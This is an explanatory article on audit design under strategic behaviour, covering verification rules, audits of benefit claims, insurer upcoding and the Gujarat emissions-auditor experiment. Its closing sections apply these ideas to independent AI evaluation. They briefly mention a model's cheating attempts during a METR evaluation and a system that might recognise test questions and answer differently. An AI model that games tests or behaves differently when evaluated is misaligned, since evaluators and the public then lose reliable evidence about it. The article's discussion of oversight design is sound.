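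Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule gives the government more on average. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold. The government should tend to favour a town that is expensive to study, or one whose value is likely to be high or easy to predict. A favoured candidate may still rarely win. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival is cheap to check and almost always looks better.

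The result assumes that there is a single prize, that checks are perfect, and that a liar loses the whole prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a winner who faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. With few claimants, the highest claim wins, but the rule limits how high or low a claim can be. Both rules give claimants less reason to exaggerate.

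### Checking everyone who could have lied

Agencies that house homeless people combine official records with applicants' own answers to questions about, for example, drug use. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask whom such an agency should audit if everyone who scores above a threshold gets help.

Let help be worth 1 to an applicant. A liar who fails an audit gets no help and pays a fine $f$. If the chance of an audit is $p$, then by the deterrence formula a lie that lifts someone over the threshold is worth $1 - (1+f)p$ on average.

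Estornell and colleagues prove that the agency should give the same chance of an audit to everyone who could have benefited from lying. It doesn't need to audit applicants who would have qualified whatever they answered, and it should always audit a report that can't be true.

Suppose 100 applicants score above the threshold, 40 of them on their records alone, and the agency can run 15 audits. If it picks at random from all 100, each has a 15% chance of being audited, and with a fine of 3 a lie gains 0.4 on average. If it picks only from the 60 who could have lied to pass, the chance rises to 25% and a lie gains nothing on average.

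Equal audit chances work here because, in the model, all lies are equally easy to tell and equally valuable if they succeed. If the agency audited one kind of claim less often, liars would switch to it. The weighted audit chances described earlier suit cases where some parties have more to gain than others.

The hard part of computing the audit policy is finding out who could have lied. This is NP-hard in general, because it can depend on complicated relations between the records and the possible answers. If the agency can quickly tell whether an applicant's records are consistent with a score below the threshold, it can also compute the audit policy quickly.

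### Limited places

When only the $k$ highest scores get help, finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. The value of a lie now depends on what others report, because a false claim may still fall short of the cutoff. Some lies aren't worth telling even without audits, so the agency would waste money checking for them, but identifying those lies can be very hard.

A simpler policy is to audit the $k$ winners with equal chances. With $B$ audits, Estornell and colleagues show that the most anyone can gain by lying exceeds the gain under the best policy by no more than

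$$1 - (1+f)\frac{B}{k},$$

or zero if that is negative. With 20 places and a fine of 3, four audits leave a difference of at most 0.2. Five audits remove the gain from lying altogether, so an agency that can afford them has no need to solve the hard problem.

When an audit removes a liar, the agency gives the place to someone else. If that person wasn't among the original winners, they may not have been at risk of an audit. The agency should check replacements too, or people will have a reason to aim for a score just below the cutoff.

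### When everyone lies at once

Estornell and colleagues measure what one person can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* instead assumes that people settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the institution.

The difference can be large. Suppose a benefit pays either 1 or 2, and half of 100 applicants qualify for the higher amount. An audit that exposes a false claim to the higher amount costs the claimant 4. If the chance of an audit is $p$, someone who qualifies for 1 gets $2 - 4p$ on average by lying and 1 by being honest, so honesty pays better when $p$ is above 25%.

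If everyone is honest, 50 people claim the higher amount, and 13 audits give each of them a 26% chance of being audited, so nobody wants to lie. But if all 100 people claim the higher amount, the same 13 audits give each a chance of only 13%. Lying is then worth 1.48, compared with 1 for honesty, so nobody wants to stop lying. The paper proves that no audit policy can rule out this second outcome with 25 or fewer audits.

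An agency avoids this dilution if it audits only the winners of a fixed number of places. With five audits among 20 winners, each winner has a 25% chance of being audited, no matter how many other people lied.

The paper also advises against setting the audit chance exactly at the threshold where people stop gaining from lying. At exactly 25%, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie. In a version where each audit costs 1, the agency's payoff per person is 0.25 at exactly 25% but almost 1.88 just above it. An agency that has only rough estimates of people's gains and losses needs a larger margin above the threshold.

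### An audit as a price on faking

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's preprint *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (September 2026) treats an audit as adding a possible loss to a false claim. In its example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report. One applicant is a point short of acceptance, which is worth 1. The applicant can make up the point by faking income or assets, raising income honestly or earning the credential. Someone caught faking loses the acceptance and incurs a penalty of 1, a total loss of 2.

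If the chance of detection is $p$, faking therefore costs an extra $2p$.

| How the applicant gains the point | Cost without audits | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fakes income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earns the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raises income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the chance of detection rises from 5% to 40%, the applicant stops faking assets and earns the credential instead, although the scoring rule and the effort honest work takes haven't changed. Whether people game a rule or improve can therefore depend on what the institution checks.

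The lender could stop the faking with detection rates below 40%. Assets need a rate of 20%, which brings the cost of faking them to 0.6, and income needs only 15%. Checking assets alone wouldn't be enough, because the applicant would fake income instead, at a cost of 0.3.

If the applicant had no honest way to gain the point, the lender would need a 40% detection rate to make faking assets cost as much as acceptance is worth. The applicant would then give up instead of improving.

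### Keeping a useful feature that people can fake

A lender that never checks claims may have to give reported assets less weight, as in the Kenyan phone trial, or ignore them. This hurts honest applicants whose assets show that they can repay. Once applicants no longer gain from faking assets, the reported figure is useful again and the lender can keep it in the score.

The weight still affects how much checking the lender needs. If the lender doubles the weight on assets, the applicant has to fake only half as much to gain the point, so faking costs 0.1 instead of 0.2. The lender then needs a detection rate of 25% instead of 20%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend designing the score and the audits together.

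They prove that the benefit of adding audits can't exceed the value of the information in the fakeable features. If assets barely predict repayment, checking them adds little. Audits are most useful when a feature predicts well, is easy to fake and has a maximum that honest people already reach. Without such a maximum, the lender could sometimes raise the threshold to a level that honest applicants reach but that is too hard to fake.

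Choosing which features to check becomes hard when people have several ways to cheat and the lender has a fixed inspection budget. Suppose every applicant can fake either a payslip or a bank statement. Checking only one deters nobody, so the first choice made by a greedy rule that picks one document at a time would bring no benefit. In general, finding the best combination within a fixed budget is NP-hard. If the lender can instead buy any number of inspections at a fixed price each, the problem can be solved efficiently, at least when the aim is to deter fakers and not just to catch them.

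All this assumes that the chance of detection depends on which feature an applicant fakes, not on the size of the lie. If larger lies are easier to detect, an applicant may do better by telling several small ones. The model also has no fixed number of places, so it leaves out one applicant displacing another.

### False accusations

A detection rate of 100% would stop faking too, but real audits sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people apply for a loan. The unqualified can reach the threshold only by faking, at a cost of 0.2, and the penalty for getting caught is again 2. Faking stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 40%. For every 10 percentage points added to the detection rate, the audits also wrongly flag another 1% of the honest applicants.

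| Detection rate | Fakers who get a loan | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 39% | 305 | about 20 | about 325 |
| Just over 40% | 0 | about 20 | about 20 |
| 80% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Above a checking rate of 40%, no fakers are left to deter, so more checking only hurts honest people. If false accusations are common or harmful enough, some qualified people will stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy is highest at the lowest rate that deters faking, provided that deterring fakers improves accuracy by more than false accusations reduce it.

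The lender could get the same deterrence with a 10% detection rate if the penalty were 8. That would save money and wrongly flag only five honest applicants instead of 20, but each of them would face a much heavier penalty. If the harm to a person grows with the square of the penalty, the total harm is four times as large. A lender that doesn't bear this harm will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, while a regulator that counts it will want more checks and milder penalties. Better evidence or a quick appeal can also reduce the number of honest applicants who are wrongly penalized.

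### Finding likely manipulators

Auditors need fewer inspections if they start with the parties most likely to be lying, but the parties reporting the highest numbers are often honest. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in American health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses, so insurers can profit by reporting diagnoses their members don't have.

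Suppose 5% of insurer A's members have a disease and it reports 10%, while 12% of insurer B's members have the disease and it reports 14%. Ranking by reported rates puts B above A, although A exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues estimate what each insurer would have reported for the same patients. They prove that, under their assumptions, these estimates can be used to rank insurers by their willingness to exaggerate, but not to measure how much any of them exaggerated.

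They tested the method on simulated data with 20 parties whose true ranking they knew. When the populations differed a lot, auditing the seven parties that one version of the method ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard tool for spotting unusual data caught 52%. Ranking by reported rates did worse than choosing at random when the differences were largest. When the populations did not differ, the method lost its advantage over the standard tool.

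Chang and colleagues also used data on 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to rank states by how readily they seemed to diagnose diabetes. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, but the correlations were weak, at 0.29 or less. The researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics, so a few correlations of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

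The method assumes that the data include every relevant difference between patients and that gaming explains any remaining gap. A state could therefore look dishonest because its better doctors find more real cases of diabetes. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to attack those least able to defend themselves, and recommend a trial period in which nobody acts on the results. Even after the trial, a high rank is a reason to examine the evidence but is not itself evidence of a lie. An auditor who always inspects the top of a published list also gives everyone a new score to manipulate, so it would be safer to choose whom to inspect by random draw and use the ranking to adjust the odds.

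### Who checks the checker

In many industries, the company under inspection chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the client after an unfavourable report. This auditor has a reason to lie, unlike the one considered so far.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions each year. The state already had formal safeguards. For instance, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than a thorough audit usually cost, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

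The two-year experiment covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, 233 of them entered the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
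3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as meeting the pollution limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same auditors also reported more honestly under the new system than when they worked for factories under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

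The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that honest auditing was useful, since more accurate reports alone wouldn't have made the air or water cleaner.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The repeat readings depend on an agency that could itself become corrupt, although it had no factory clients during the experiment.

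### Repeating AI tests

An AI developer that tests its own model, or pays an outside evaluator to do so, has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's factories. A similar system would assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests.

Scores vary by chance, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a developer reports 80% on 500 questions. A second evaluator using 500 new questions of the same difficulty could easily get a score up to 5 points higher or lower, so a result of 77% wouldn't show that the developer lied.

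Repeating the test on the original questions gives a closer comparison, but it detects only false reporting. If the developer trained the model on the answers, the second evaluator will get the same inflated score. New questions can reveal this problem.

### Proving which model was tested

A repeat test is of little use if customers get a different model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with that of the tested version. Changing even one number will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The evaluator also has to record the instructions, tools and settings used in the test, because these can change the results even when the weights stay the same.

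This is harder when the developer runs the model only on its own servers, since outsiders can't see which file is in use. An evaluator can send the same questions through the test connection and through ordinary customer accounts, then compare the answers. Different answers may expose a switch, but similar answers don't rule one out, especially if the system can recognise the questions. Arena relies on the developer's written confirmation, which makes a false statement easier to punish but no easier to detect. Stronger proof would require access to the developer's servers.

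### Access to the logs

Evaluators also need logs of what a model did during a test. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts, and an evaluator who saw only which tasks the model passed couldn't have identified those attempts.

Logs are most reliable when the evaluator runs the test and collects them directly, because a developer that supplies them later can leave some out. But access to a developer's systems can expose trade secrets, and the evaluator may have to sign an agreement that limits what it can publish. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to report a problem is not independent, even with full access.

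Evaluators can make false accusations here too. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct repairs, and a model that uses an unusual method may look as if it cheated. Developers should be able to respond to a finding before the evaluator publishes it, but not to block its publication.

### What AI companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

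Later that month both companies signed an accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

By early October the two pledges were less than four weeks old and had little record. Their value will depend on details that a promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle, such as who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can compare the tested model with the released one, and whether the company can dismiss them after a bad report. Gujarat's factories had been admitting outside auditors since 1996, but the audit reports became much more reliable only after the factories stopped choosing and paying the auditors and someone began to repeat the auditors' measurements.
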